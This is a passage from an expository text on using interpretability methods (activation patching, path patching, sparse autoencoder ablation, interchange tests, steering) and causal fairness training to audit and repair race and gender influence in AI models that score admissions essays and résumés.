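Vig and colleagues did this in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They gave it openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "he" or "she". The model gave "he" 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They call the proportional change in this ratio the total effect, which here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

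They then treated parts of the network as mediators and applied Pearl's definitions. For an auditor comparing an original file with an altered one, the same calculation is:

- total effect = score(altered file) − score(original file)
- effect that bypasses the chosen activations = score(altered file, with those activations from the original) − score(original file)
- effect through the chosen activations = score(original file, with those activations from the altered file) − score(original file)

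Some of the mediators were attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one word's position to another's. On sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, swapping 10 of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as swapping all of them. Most of the effect came from the middle layers. A copy of the network with random weights showed almost no gender effect, so the effect came from training.

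This technique is now usually called activation patching. It splices activations from one input into the model's run on another and measures how much the output changes. It doesn't show what the patched activations mean. A head that carries information about gender may also carry information about grammar, and the result doesn't show whether its influence belongs to a permitted or a forbidden pathway. Patching one component at a time can also miss influence that is spread across many components. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) examines a network that makes predictions from tables, using medical records of young children and criminal records of Florida defendants. When the network's layers were switched off one at a time, no single layer accounted for more than 1.6 percent of the effect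 of race.

Their article also shows how easy it is to confuse the two graphs. They took the activations at one layer as the mediator, so their "direct effect" is any influence of race that bypasses those activations. Yet after reducing it, they concluded that the improvement came through the direct effect of race "rather than effects mediated by correlated features". Correlated features, such as a defendant's previous offences, are mediators in the world. Race's influence through previous offences could bypass the chosen layer, and the influence of the race entry itself could pass through it. To check a rule that permits the use of previous offences, an auditor needs to change the race entry and leave the offences alone. Anderson and colleagues did create such pairs, along with others in which a language model also changed whatever it identified as affected by race, but splitting the effect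 at a layer does not separate the influence of the race entry from the influence through previous offences.

### Patching a single path

When an engineer patches a component, everything downstream receives the new value. Path patching sends it along one route only. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the technique to study how one attention head, the sender, influences a later component, the receiver:

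1. Run the model on the original text and on the altered text, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original text again with the sender set to its altered value and the other attention heads frozen at their original values. Save what the receiver would have computed.
3. Run the original text once more, changing only the receiver to the saved value, and measure the change in the output.

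Freezing the other heads removes every route that passes through one of them on its way to the receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. A researcher names the paths that she believes matter, feeds them the original text, and feeds the altered text to all the others. If she is right, the output should not change. They show that this is an exact, deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. It also resembles a test of a pathway rule. If P is the set of permitted paths in the network, the auditor measures

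unexplained effect = average of |score(original everywhere) − score(original along P, altered elsewhere)|

and expects it to be close to zero. The vertical bars stop gains for some applicants from cancelling losses for others. An auditor worried about rare failures can report the largest change as well as the average.

Even simple behaviour can involve more paths than researchers expect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a tiny two-layer model repeats a phrase it has already seen. The standard explanation involves two types of attention head working in sequence, but the paths in that explanation accounted for only 28 percent of the effect. Adding more paths over three rounds raised this to 73.5 percent. A model that reads application essays is far larger, and its behaviour is much harder to define.

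The test shows that the named paths are sufficient to produce the output, which is weaker than showing that the other paths do nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, in which any majority is enough to fix the result. Suppose a model that reads admissions essays decides by the majority output of five paths, three of which respond to perseverance and two to race. If the three perseverance paths agree, an auditor can swap the race input to the other two without changing the outcome. If an essay splits the three, race would decide the outcome. The auditor therefore needs to include borderline essays in the test, and the result applies only to the kinds of essay tested.

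### Sparse autoencoder features

Heads and layers are convenient places to splice, but they seldom correspond to concepts, because a network can mix many concepts in the same activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that is meant to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a much longer list, called features, and its training penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers work out what each feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active. They can ablate a feature by setting it to zero, rebuilding the activations and letting the model continue.

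Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used such features to test whether a model could lose its stereotypes and still recognise people's race and gender. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B five labelling tasks. Two tested recognition by having it label names by race or gender. The other three had it label 41 professions by race, gender or level of education. Any consistent answer about the race of an engineer or a janitor is a stereotype. Shan and Mueller measured skew as the distance between the model's answers and a reference, using an even split for race and gender and official US figures for education.

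Features were chosen either by attribution, which selects those with the most influence on the model's answer, or by correlation, which selects those most active when a given group is present. In each case, the top 100 features in a layer were ablated.

| Features ablated | Chosen by | Skew in labelling professions | Change in skew | Accuracy in labelling names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from the names task | attribution | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
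| Race, from the names task | correlation | 0.910 → 1.125 | +23.6% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Gender, from the names task | attribution | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Education | attribution | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5% | not applicable |
| Education | correlation | 1.692 → 1.172 | −30.7% | not applicable |

The first row is encouraging for pathway rules. An essay reader has to recognise that a writer is Black to understand why it hurt when classmates called her a quota admission, but must not give her credit for being Black. Ablation removed about a third of the racial skew and left recognition of names almost intact, so the skew and the recognition are at least partly separate in this model.

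The rest of the table shows that ablation can go badly wrong. Removing the features that were active when a race was present made racial stereotyping worse. In the education task, ablating the features with the most influence made the model fall back on its most common answer, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". For teachers, the model had answered "Bachelor" 75 percent of the time and "Master" the rest, and afterwards it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, it had mostly answered "Master", and afterwards it answered "Bachelor" 86 percent of the time and "High school" the rest.

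It is also unclear what the successful ablations removed. The most influential features responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code, and hardly at all to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with certain groups. Alternatively, these features may help the model produce the neatly formatted list that every task required. When the researchers put the label before the word instead of after it, ablating race features reduced accuracy and increased the racial skew. The gender result held up better on ordinary sentences. On sentences where the pronoun contradicted the stereotype for an occupation, ablation raised accuracy from 69.6 to 79.6 percent.

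*Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports a similar problem with individual neurons. It selected neurons by how strongly they responded to a change in demographic details, ignoring the direction of the response. As it set more of them to zero, the overall bias could reverse. An auditor who sees bias fall after an ablation should therefore not conclude that she has found the forbidden pathway. A pathway rule concerns what the model would do if the applicant's race were different. To test that, she has to swap values, because ablation only shows what the model does when a feature is missing.

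### Interchange tests

An interchange test starts with a proposed causal graph and checks whether the model's activations behave as the graph predicts, whereas the methods described so far start with part of a network and are used to find out what it does. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) ran this test on Gemma 2B, which had to accept or reject invented university applicants. Each profile gave the applicant's name, grade average, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. The variable in their proposed graph was the applicant's race, as inferred from the name.

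Suppose the target file belongs to Connor and the source file belongs to Lakesha, who has different grades. If some group of activations stands for race, copying it from Lakesha's run into Connor's should produce the decision that the model gives to Connor's grades under Lakesha's name. Nguyen and Tan expected the representation to be a subspace, a set of directions that cuts across many activations, so they copied only that part:

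new activations = (part of Connor's outside the subspace) + (part of Lakesha's inside it)

They trained the subspace to reproduce the predicted decisions, then tested it on new pairs. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs in which the decision matches the prediction. They balanced the pairs, so a useless subspace would score about 50 percent. The best subspace for admissions scored 85 percent, at the tenth layer and the last position in the prompt, just before the model answered. The best score at the end of the name was 66 percent. A similar model from Meta, LLaMA 3.2 3B, reached 72 percent.

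An accuracy of 85 percent shows that the model had a usable representation of something names convey, but the experiment does not quite establish that it was race. Nguyen and Tan worked out each predicted decision by changing the name, so the subspace could include anything about a name that affects admission, such as the social class it suggests. The subspace also had 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for other information.

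The subspace also depended on how the profile was written. Its interchange accuracy was no better than a random subspace's when Nguyen and Tan presented the same facts as a bulleted list, or when the profile stated the applicant's race outright. An auditor therefore can't find a subspace for race once and reuse it for every application form. She would also have to search again after each retraining. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, a 2026 study of 29 models, found that alignment training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, moved the internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and those of race and gender towards higher odds.

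### A test for the essay reader

An auditor can combine these methods to test the essay exception on the church essay, whose author kept a maths group going through a winter without heating. The auditor checks whether an AI reader gives this applicant as much credit as it would give a Lutheran who did the same.

She first has to find the representation of shown perseverance. She writes pairs of essays in which the author keeps the group going in one version and closes it until spring in the other, and she uses each church, school and neighbourhood equally often in both versions. Without this balance, she might find activations that respond to a mixture of perseverance and race. She then runs interchange tests, copying the perseverance activations from a "kept going" essay into a "closed" one. This should raise the score about as much as changing the text would. If it doesn't, she has not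 found the representation and should stop.

Next she makes two versions of the church essay, identical except that one names an AME church and the other a Lutheran one. She asks the model for a score with no written reasoning, because reasoning could carry the influence of race forward in the text. The names of the churches may break into different numbers of pieces, which would put the same sentence at different positions in the two runs, so she makes her swaps at the final position. She then needs four scores. The table gives invented results for four different AI readers:

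| | AME essay, unaltered | Lutheran essay, unaltered | Lutheran essay, perseverance held at its AME value | AME essay, perseverance set to its Lutheran value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence of race | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Bonus for race | 70 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| Race raises the estimate of perseverance | 70 | 66 | 70 | 66 |
| Two influences that cancel out | 70 | 70 | 74 | 66 |

For the third column of scores, the auditor holds the perseverance representation fixed and changes the clue about race. A reader that follows the rule should still give 70. If the score changes, race is affecting the decision by a route that bypasses perseverance, which breaks the rule. The reader could be adding a flat bonus or rewarding the same perseverance more highly in a Black applicant. To tell which, the auditor removes the cold winter from both essays and checks whether the scores fall by the same amount.

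In the last column, the clue about race can act only through the perseverance representation. If the score falls to 66, the reader has still broken the rule, even though perseverance is the permitted mediator. The two essays describe exactly the same winter, so the reader inferred more perseverance from the AME essay because of the church's name, and the perseverance representation itself encodes race. A human admissions reader would break the rule in the same way by marking up every Black applicant's determination because of a group average.

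The two columns distinguish a bonus for race from a more generous reading of the same evidence, which nobody could do for Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary admissions officer. This works as long as the auditor has located the right activations. If she has found only some of the perseverance activations, an inflated estimate of perseverance can still affect the decision through the ones she missed, and she would mistake it for a bonus. She can also make the opposite mistake if the activations she chose carry information about race, because a bonus can then act through them. Either mistake would mislead someone trying to repair the model, but the verdict on the church essay would be the same, because the rule forbids both the bonus and the inflated estimate.

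Swapping the two churches, without any patching, would have exposed the second and third readers. It would have missed the fourth, which takes four points off the AME essay by one route and adds four by another, so the score doesn't change. For this essay, the fourth reader satisfies the rule if the rule requires only equal scores for equal perseverance. In an essay about a summer job, with little perseverance to inflate, the penalty could remain without the credit to offset it. If the rule forbids treating race as a reason at all, the reader breaks it on both routes.

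No real network will return exactly 70 in every column, so the auditor needs to know how much the score moves when nothing relevant has changed. To measure this, she should also swap the Lutheran church for a Presbyterian one. Splicing can itself disturb a model, because it combines activations that might never occur together in an ordinary run. She can measure that effect by splicing in perseverance activations from a different essay that shows the same perseverance and names the same church. Only changes clearly larger than those in these two tests count against the reader.

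### When a representation of merit encodes race

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found something close to the third and fourth readers in real models. To look for a representation of a user's expertise, they averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. They took the difference as the direction of expertise and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along it.

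The researchers then asked the models professional questions and added a few words about the user. Adults received higher expertise scores than children, as they should. But mentioning race, gender or income also changed the score, and the changes differed between models. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users described as white or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B gave relatively high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the models' answers hardly varied with race or gender, so a test of reading level alone would have found little.

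The direction could also change hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B approved 49.6 percent of a set of IT applicants. Fuentes and Mueller raised this to 74.6 percent by pushing the model's activations towards expertise, and lowered it to 24.8 percent by pushing them the other way. When the résumés had names suggesting different races and genders, the expertise scores differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The differences in scores may have been too small to change many decisions, or something else in the model may have offset them, as in the fourth reader.

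A third possibility is that the model did not rely much on this direction without intervention. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, although pushing the activations far enough in the opposite direction still cut its hiring rate from 95.3 to 41.2 percent. A large push shows that a direction can affect decisions, but the essay test inserts only the difference that the church's name produces, so it measures an influence that actually occurs when the model reads a file.

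The quota essay needs a different standard, because the classmates' insult would make no sense if the text gave the author another race. An auditor could instead try to leave the words alone and replace the part of the model's activations that represents the author's race. If she holds perseverance fixed, the score should stay the same, as before. But if she lets the change affect the score through perseverance, some fall is legitimate, because the insult is much of what the author had to overcome and it depends on the author's race.

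The same route through the network is forbidden for the church essay but partly permitted for the quota essay, because only the second applicant presented her race as part of what she had overcome. The auditor cannot determine from the activations how large a drop in the model's score to accept. She could ask several admissions readers to rate the perseverance in the quota essay, first as written and then with the insult removed, and compare the drop in their ratings with the model's. If the readers disagree widely, the university has not yet decided what its rule requires for such essays.

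## Building or altering a model so that it obeys

A developer whose model breaks a pathway rule has to remove the forbidden influence and keep the permitted influence. She can constrain the model during training, correct the information it receives about each applicant, or edit its activations as it runs. But she first has to decide what the repaired decisions should be, because there is usually more than one way to satisfy the rule.

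### Several ways to treat two groups alike

At the invented university with two departments, the easy department breaks the rule by admitting 60 percent of its applicants from group 0 but only 50 percent from group 1. If it admits 60 percent from both groups, group 1's overall admission rate rises from 0.29 to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, while group 0's stays at 0.48. The remaining gap of 0.16 is due entirely to the groups' different choices of department, which the rule permits.

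This repair needs more places. If each group has 1,000 applicants, the easy department would have to admit 600 people instead of the current 570. It could instead keep the 570 places and admit both groups at 57 percent, or lower group 0's rate to match group 1's.

| Admission rate at the easy department | Group 0 overall | Group 1 overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for group 0, 50% for group 1 (now) | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
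| 60% for everyone | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 57% for everyone | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

All three repairs reduce the direct effect to zero, and the last leaves the smallest gap, although it helps nobody. Chiappa and Gillam had to choose between such repairs when they altered the Berkeley data to favour men and penalise women. Neither sex's treatment was a neutral baseline, so they averaged over the two. A developer who only tells her software to remove the direct effect will get whichever repair the software's default baseline produces.

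### Limiting the forbidden effect during training

Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser built the rule into training in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018). As Chiappa and Gillam describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph and mark the forbidden pathways.
2. Write the effect along those pathways as a formula in the model's parameters.
3. Choose the parameters that fit the data best among those that keep this effect within a narrow range around zero.
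4. When deciding about a new applicant, average over every variable that the attribute influences along a forbidden pathway, instead of using the applicant's own values.

The fourth step loses information about individual applicants. In the invented scoring system, worse schools lower the test marks of group 1 members by six, and the model subtracts three more for group membership itself. The rule permits group to affect the score only through the essay. One applicant from group 1 has 64 for the test and 17 for the essay, and the university admits anyone who scores at least 85. Training can stop the model from penalising his group, but his 64 already includes the effect of his school. The method therefore replaces his test mark with an average. If that average is 65, he scores 82 and the university rejects him. Anyone else with the same essay mark would also score 82, however well or badly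 they did on the test.

The formula in the second step is also hard to calculate unless the model is simple, so Nabi and Shpitser relied on approximations and mostly linear relationships. They tried the method on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They did not permit sex to affect the prediction directly or through marital status, and kept the forbidden effect between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy fell from 82 to 72 percent.

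### Correcting the applicant's record

Chiappa and Gillam keep the applicant's own information and remove only the part that came through a forbidden pathway. They infer his talent from his test mark, then recalculate the mark without the effect of group, which gives 70 instead of 64. When the penalty for group is also removed, he scores 87 and is admitted.

Any variable that depends on a corrected variable needs correcting too. If the school used test marks to place pupils in advanced classes, and the model also uses class placement as an input, the developer has to recalculate the pupil's placement from his corrected mark of 70. If the rule permits group to affect placement in some other way, she leaves that effect unchanged.

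The correction is only as accurate as the model's equations. Suppose this applicant's school actually lowered his mark by 10. His talent is then 14 and his mark should be 74, but a model that assumes a reduction of 6 will attribute the other 4 marks to a lack of talent. If this happens throughout group 1, the hidden "talent" variable will include the influence that the developer meant to remove. Chiappa and Gillam therefore penalise the model during training if the values it infers for the hidden variables are distributed differently in the two groups.

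On the same census records and forbidden pathways, this penalty greatly reduced the difference between the sexes. The corrected predictions were 79.4 percent accurate after 15,000 training steps, but accuracy fell to 74.0 percent after 20,000 steps, no better than a dummy classifier. Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether enforcing similarity always simplifies the hidden variables this much or whether their particular penalty was the cause. On a smaller set of German loan records, the correction did not reduce accuracy at the end of training.

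Correcting a mark also raises a legal problem, because the developer must know the applicant's group and add points on that basis. The 1991 amendment to Title VII bans employers from adjusting test scores by race, so an American employer could not safely use this method to undo the effect of bad schools on a hiring test. The developer would have to find a better test, or a model that meets the rule without using group when it scores applicants.

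### Keeping permitted influence at its original size

Leaving group out of the inputs can make a permitted pathway carry too much. In the car insurance example, a large engine added €50 to expected claims, but a model that saw only engine size charged €100 more for one, because drivers with large engines were more likely to be men. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, rule this out with a second condition. They look for the most accurate predictor that satisfies both:

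- effect along each forbidden pathway = 0
- effect along each permitted pathway = its effect on the real outcome

The second condition limits the extra charge for a large engine to €50.

This condition also requires the developer to choose a baseline group. In the two-department example, the effect through choice of department is 16 points if the departments treat everyone like group 0 and 12 points if they treat everyone like group 1. The gap that results from keeping the permitted effect "unchanged" therefore depends on which group she chooses.

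To train the predictor, Plečko and Bareinboim add a penalty to its ordinary error:

total = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared departures from the two conditions)

If λ is too small, the model fails to meet the conditions, and if it is too large, the model predicts badly. The search for a suitable value starts with a wide range and repeatedly halves it. At each step, a network is trained with λ at the midpoint and checked on separate records for any effect that differs significantly from its target. If there is one, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.

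This search ends near the weakest penalty that the check fails to reject. The check can miss a large violation in a small sample, so a developer with few records would end up with a weakly penalised model that still passes. Requiring the whole confidence interval for each forbidden effect to lie within a stated tolerance would be safer. The conditions also apply only to averages, and the calculation assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

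### Generating text with chosen effects removed

A language model that writes about people produces many related facts at once, such as a person's education, job and salary. Okanović and colleagues built Causally Fair Generation, published in October 2026, to control how an attribute affects all of them. Their analyst, who wanted stories about job applicants in which sex affects salary only through education, would use it like this:

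1. A language model picks out the variables that her request supplies or asks for.
2. A statistical model estimates how those variables are related in survey data from a real population.
3. She takes a causal graph from a library, or a language model proposes one.
4. She chooses which effects to remove and which mediators to exempt, and the software adjusts the survey data to match.
5. The software draws one record from the adjusted data, and a language model writes a story around it.

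The fourth step changes people's values but keeps their rank. For example, a woman who earns more than 70 percent of comparable women would get a salary higher than 70 percent of comparable men earn. This assumes that she would have held the same rank as a man, which no data can show. The system needs this assumption when the exempted mediators aren't backward closed, meaning that the analyst has permitted a mediator but not every cause of it that sex influences.

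The method seems to work because the language model never chooses the salary. Okanović and colleagues also tried putting the correct probabilities in the prompt and letting the model choose. With Llama 3 8B, the gaps between groups in the final outcomes then differed from their true values by an average of 12.42 percentage points, compared with 0.63 when the software set the facts in advance.

In tests of four language models on three American surveys and an artificial population, removing every effect cut the average gap in final outcomes, such as diabetes or a low salary, from 6.56 points to 0.54. The separate effects were also small, so the low total did not come from large effects cancelling out.

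The results are less clear when one pathway stays open. In the artificial population, the gap in low salaries fell from 9.27 points to 4.15 when the researchers permitted the effect through education and removed all others. Some gap should remain, but the figures do not show how much of the 4.15 comes through education. When the researchers tried to remove only the direct effect of sex, 2.25 of its 6.65 points remained, which the exemption for education does not cover. They had written the equations for this population, so they could have calculated the permitted effect exactly and compared it with the remaining gap. Their mathematical guarantee applies only when every effect is removed.

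The system also needs good population data and a credible causal graph. It writes about fictional people. If someone enters a real applicant's education and job, sex has already influenced those facts. Okanović and colleagues suggest replacing them with the values from the adjusted data. That is harmless in a story, but an employer who did it would be assessing a woman on a job she never held.

### Editing race out of the activations

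A developer whose model judges real applicants can leave their files unchanged and alter the network's internal processing instead. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took this approach after finding that prompt instructions were unreliable. They gave models real IT résumés under different names, with a warning not to discriminate. The warning seemed to work in a simple test. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percent, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

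When Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from the culture description for Meta, a gap of similar size remained, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the gap's direction.

To remove the influence of race, they first averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction for race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

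new activations = old activations + (midpoint − position along the race direction) × race direction

They did the same for gender, at every layer and every position in the text. In the four open models they edited, the gaps fell to under 1 percent in most cases and under 2.5 percent in all. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The directions came from invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés, whereas the subspace Nguyen and Tan found for race failed when they changed the format of an applicant's profile.

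This edit suits a rule that race should make no difference once the résumé is fixed. It is riskier under the essay exception, because the model may need to represent race to follow a permitted pathway. A model that can't represent the race of the quota essay's author may not account for why her classmates' insult hurt, and so may underestimate the determination it took to stay and run the study group.

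Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the edit leaves permitted pathways open. They say that it need not erase everything a model knows about race. In Shan and Mueller's experiment, a model became less stereotyped but could still recognise names by race, which gives some reason for hope. An auditor could test this by scoring the quota essay with and without the insult, before and after the edit. Suppose the insult adds 6 points in the original model and 1 point in the edited one. If admissions readers think it deserves about 6, the edit has closed most of a permitted pathway.

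The edit may also remove permitted influence from ordinary résumés. Karvonen and Marks added a résumé line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference. Karvonen and Marks treat the reduction as their best evidence that the preference was about race, while acknowledging that colleges also differ in prestige, region and academic focus. If the race direction also carries some of that information, the edit would remove it even for an employer who may lawfully consider where people studied.

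A more selective edit would let the model use race to understand an essay but not to score it. The developer could run the model unedited, save the activations that represent perseverance, and insert them into a second run with race neutralised. This would preserve the permitted credit for the quota essay. But in the church essay, the applicant never mentions her race, and any extra perseverance the model infers from the AME church would also carry over. The developer would need to treat the two essays differently, and so would first have to decide whether each applicant has presented race as part of what she overcame.

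### Steering at a single layer

In November 2026, Anderson and colleagues published a lighter edit for a network that makes predictions from tables. They ran each record through the network twice, with a different race the second time, and used the difference in activations at one layer as a steering vector. To weaken the influence of race, they multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations. They made the altered records in two ways, either changing only the race entry or having a language model also change the entries it predicted race would affect.

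Anderson and colleagues learned a vector of each kind from each of two data sets, one on urinary infections in children and one on Florida defendants, and tested all four vectors on both. The total effect of race fell in seven of the eight cases, including all four in which the vector came from the other data set. Accuracy dropped by as much as 5.5 points. The exception was the vector learned by changing only the race entry in the Florida records, when applied to those same records. In this case, the effect of race fell slightly at first and then grew as the steering strength increased. At the strength used for all the comparisons, it was 0.165 higher on the probability scale than with no steering.

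Karvonen and Marks move activations to a fixed midpoint along the race direction, so the activations cannot overshoot it. A steering vector moves activations further as its strength increases, and a developer has to measure the result at each setting.

Steering does not solve the problem of permitted pathways either. If a rule lets a model consider previous offences, the developer should learn the vector from records in which only the race entry changes. Those vectors produced the three largest reductions in the effect, but also the only increase. Vectors learned from the language model's versions reduced the effect by 0.018 to 0.088 with little or no loss of accuracy. But they may also weaken the influence of previous offences, because the language model could change those too.

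### The cost of closing a pathway

Plečko and Bareinboim measure what a rule costs with the path-specific excess loss, which is the increase in a model's prediction error when the developer closes one more pathway:

excess loss = error after closing the pathway − error before closing it

The losses from closing each pathway in turn add up to the total loss. As with the effects themselves, the loss attributed to each pathway depends on the order. Plečko and Bareinboim separate direct effects, indirect effects and associations through confounders, and report the average loss for each over the six possible orders.

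In their census data on the salaries of US government employees, blocking the indirect pathway through family status, education and job details reduced accuracy the most. Blocking the direct pathway from sex to salary reduced the gap most per unit of added error. The hypothetical team in their example therefore removes the direct effect and keeps the rest.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the method used to block a pathway. Suppose an outcome depends only on a qualification, which differs by 2 points on average between two equally large groups and has a variance of 9 within each group. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's conditions, a linear model has to ignore the qualification, which raises its mean squared error by 10. Nine of those ten units come from differences between people in the same group. Chiappa and Gillam's correction would remove only the difference between the groups and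 raise the error by 1, but it would have to use each applicant's group.

Plečko and Bareinboim cite rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted a loss of accuracy as part of the justification for a practice. An employer might therefore offer a large excess loss from removing a pathway as evidence that it needs the pathway. A judge should ask what the model was predicting, because a model can gain accuracy by reproducing discrimination in the data. In the altered Berkeley data, a model that used both sex and department was right about 71.6 percent of decisions, and one that used department alone was right about 67.9 percent. The first model gained those 3.7 points by reproducing discrimination that Chiappa and Gillam had added to the data. Their method scored 67.1 percent, so the accuracy it really lost was the 0.8 points between it and the department-only model.

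### A policy that everyone would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise a more general objection. They consider a college with limited places, and people who judge its admissions policy by adding up the value of each student it admits:

value of admitting someone = chance of graduating + λ × (1 if from the underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

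Each person's λ can be zero or higher, so some people care only about graduation and others also care about diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions and for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy constrained by path-specific fairness is worse for all of these people than some other policy with the same number of places. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences in the data. The proof also covers other preferences, provided that people agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group.

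In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, a college saw only each applicant's race and test score. Its rule let race affect admission through academic preparation, but not through the effect of educational opportunities, such as access to coaching, on the test score itself. The best policy that satisfied this rule was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission. Other policies admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

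Under the rule, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of their counterparts, the people they might have been with a different race and a different score. For the applicants with the highest chance, this is possible only if every counterpart has that same chance. If counterparts can have any score, everyone in the other group must therefore have the highest chance. The same argument starting from the other group shows that everyone in the first group must have it too, so admission becomes a lottery.

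The argument fails if race changes everyone's score by the same amount, because the college can then use cut-offs that differ by that amount. The invented scoring system works this way, so a correction could recover one applicant's exact mark. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects to vary from person to person. A college can also avoid the lottery by applying the rule to averages over broader groups of applicants, but its policy will usually still be one that everyone would reject.

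Whether the rule leads to a lottery also depends on which pathway it forbids. Under the essay exception, an applicant's counterpart has a different race but has shown the same quality. The same argument then implies only that people who show equal quality must have an equal chance, which the exception already requires.

### Preferences that the law may not share

The theorem concerns people who may value group membership for its own sake, since λ gives it direct weight. Nilforoshan and colleagues wrote when universities could still consider race in this way, and one of their examples of a path-specific rule lets an affirmative action policy use race directly. A year later, in *SFFA*, the Supreme Court forbade universities to act on that preference.

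They also show that for these people every efficient policy has a cut-off for each group. Title VII bans employers from using different cut-offs by race. Even someone who cares only about graduation (λ = 0) would want the college to use race whenever it helps predict graduation among applicants with the same test score. That is statistical discrimination, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Manhart* even though the employer's figures were accurate.

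The theorem compares a constrained policy with every policy that has the same number of places, including unlawful ones, so it does not establish that a better lawful policy exists. A defender of a pathway rule can reply that the better policy may be unlawful for any university or employer to adopt.

This reply is convincing for a rule about how decision-makers treat people. A university that must not give credit for race has not failed merely because some other use of race would have produced more graduates. The reply is weaker for a rule that legislators adopt to improve the prospects of a disadvantaged group. In the simulation, forbidding the pathway through the test gave places to fewer members of that group than other policies would have, which legislators would need to know before forbidding it. They could also compare the lottery with a single test-score cut-off, which ignores race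 and would probably produce more graduates. American law often allows such a cut-off, subject to disparate-impact claims.

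## What interpretability must supply before compliance is verified

Suppose an auditor has found the activations that represent perseverance in an AI essay reader, and has shown that raising them raises the score. She has found the permitted pathway, but the essay exception lets race count *only* through what the essay shows. The network could also have a route that runs straight from the name of a church to the score. To verify compliance, she has to show that this route, and any others she hasn't thought of, have almost no influence on the score.

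### Dividing the claim into testable parts

The difference between a model's scores for the AME and Lutheran versions of the church essay has two parts:

inflation = score(AME) − score(AME, with perseverance set to its Lutheran value)

leftover = score(AME, with perseverance set to its Lutheran value) − score(Lutheran)

Inflation is the influence that passes through the model's estimate of perseverance, and leftover is the influence that bypasses it. Each must be close to zero, because they can cancel each other out. If neither exceeds 1 point in either direction, the two scores differ by at most 2 points.

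An auditor needs five things before she can turn such measurements into a verdict on the model:

1. a tested match between the activations and the legal concept of perseverance
2. a limit on the leftover influence
3. tests that cover the kinds of essay the model will meet in use
4. evidence that the perseverance activations do not carry race themselves
5. new checks whenever the model changes

The match matters most for the quota essay, where some of the influence through perseverance is legitimate. Whoever chooses the "perseverance" activations therefore decides how much influence the audit counts as legitimate.

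### Matching activations to a legal concept

The simple model has to be a causal abstraction of the network, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sums up as the two having the same counterfactual behaviour.

Switching neurons off can mislead an auditor about what information they hold. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing, so the chosen neurons seemed to represent the capital. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed those neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held information about the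 particular city. This is another reason for an auditor to swap in values from other essays instead of switching neurons off.

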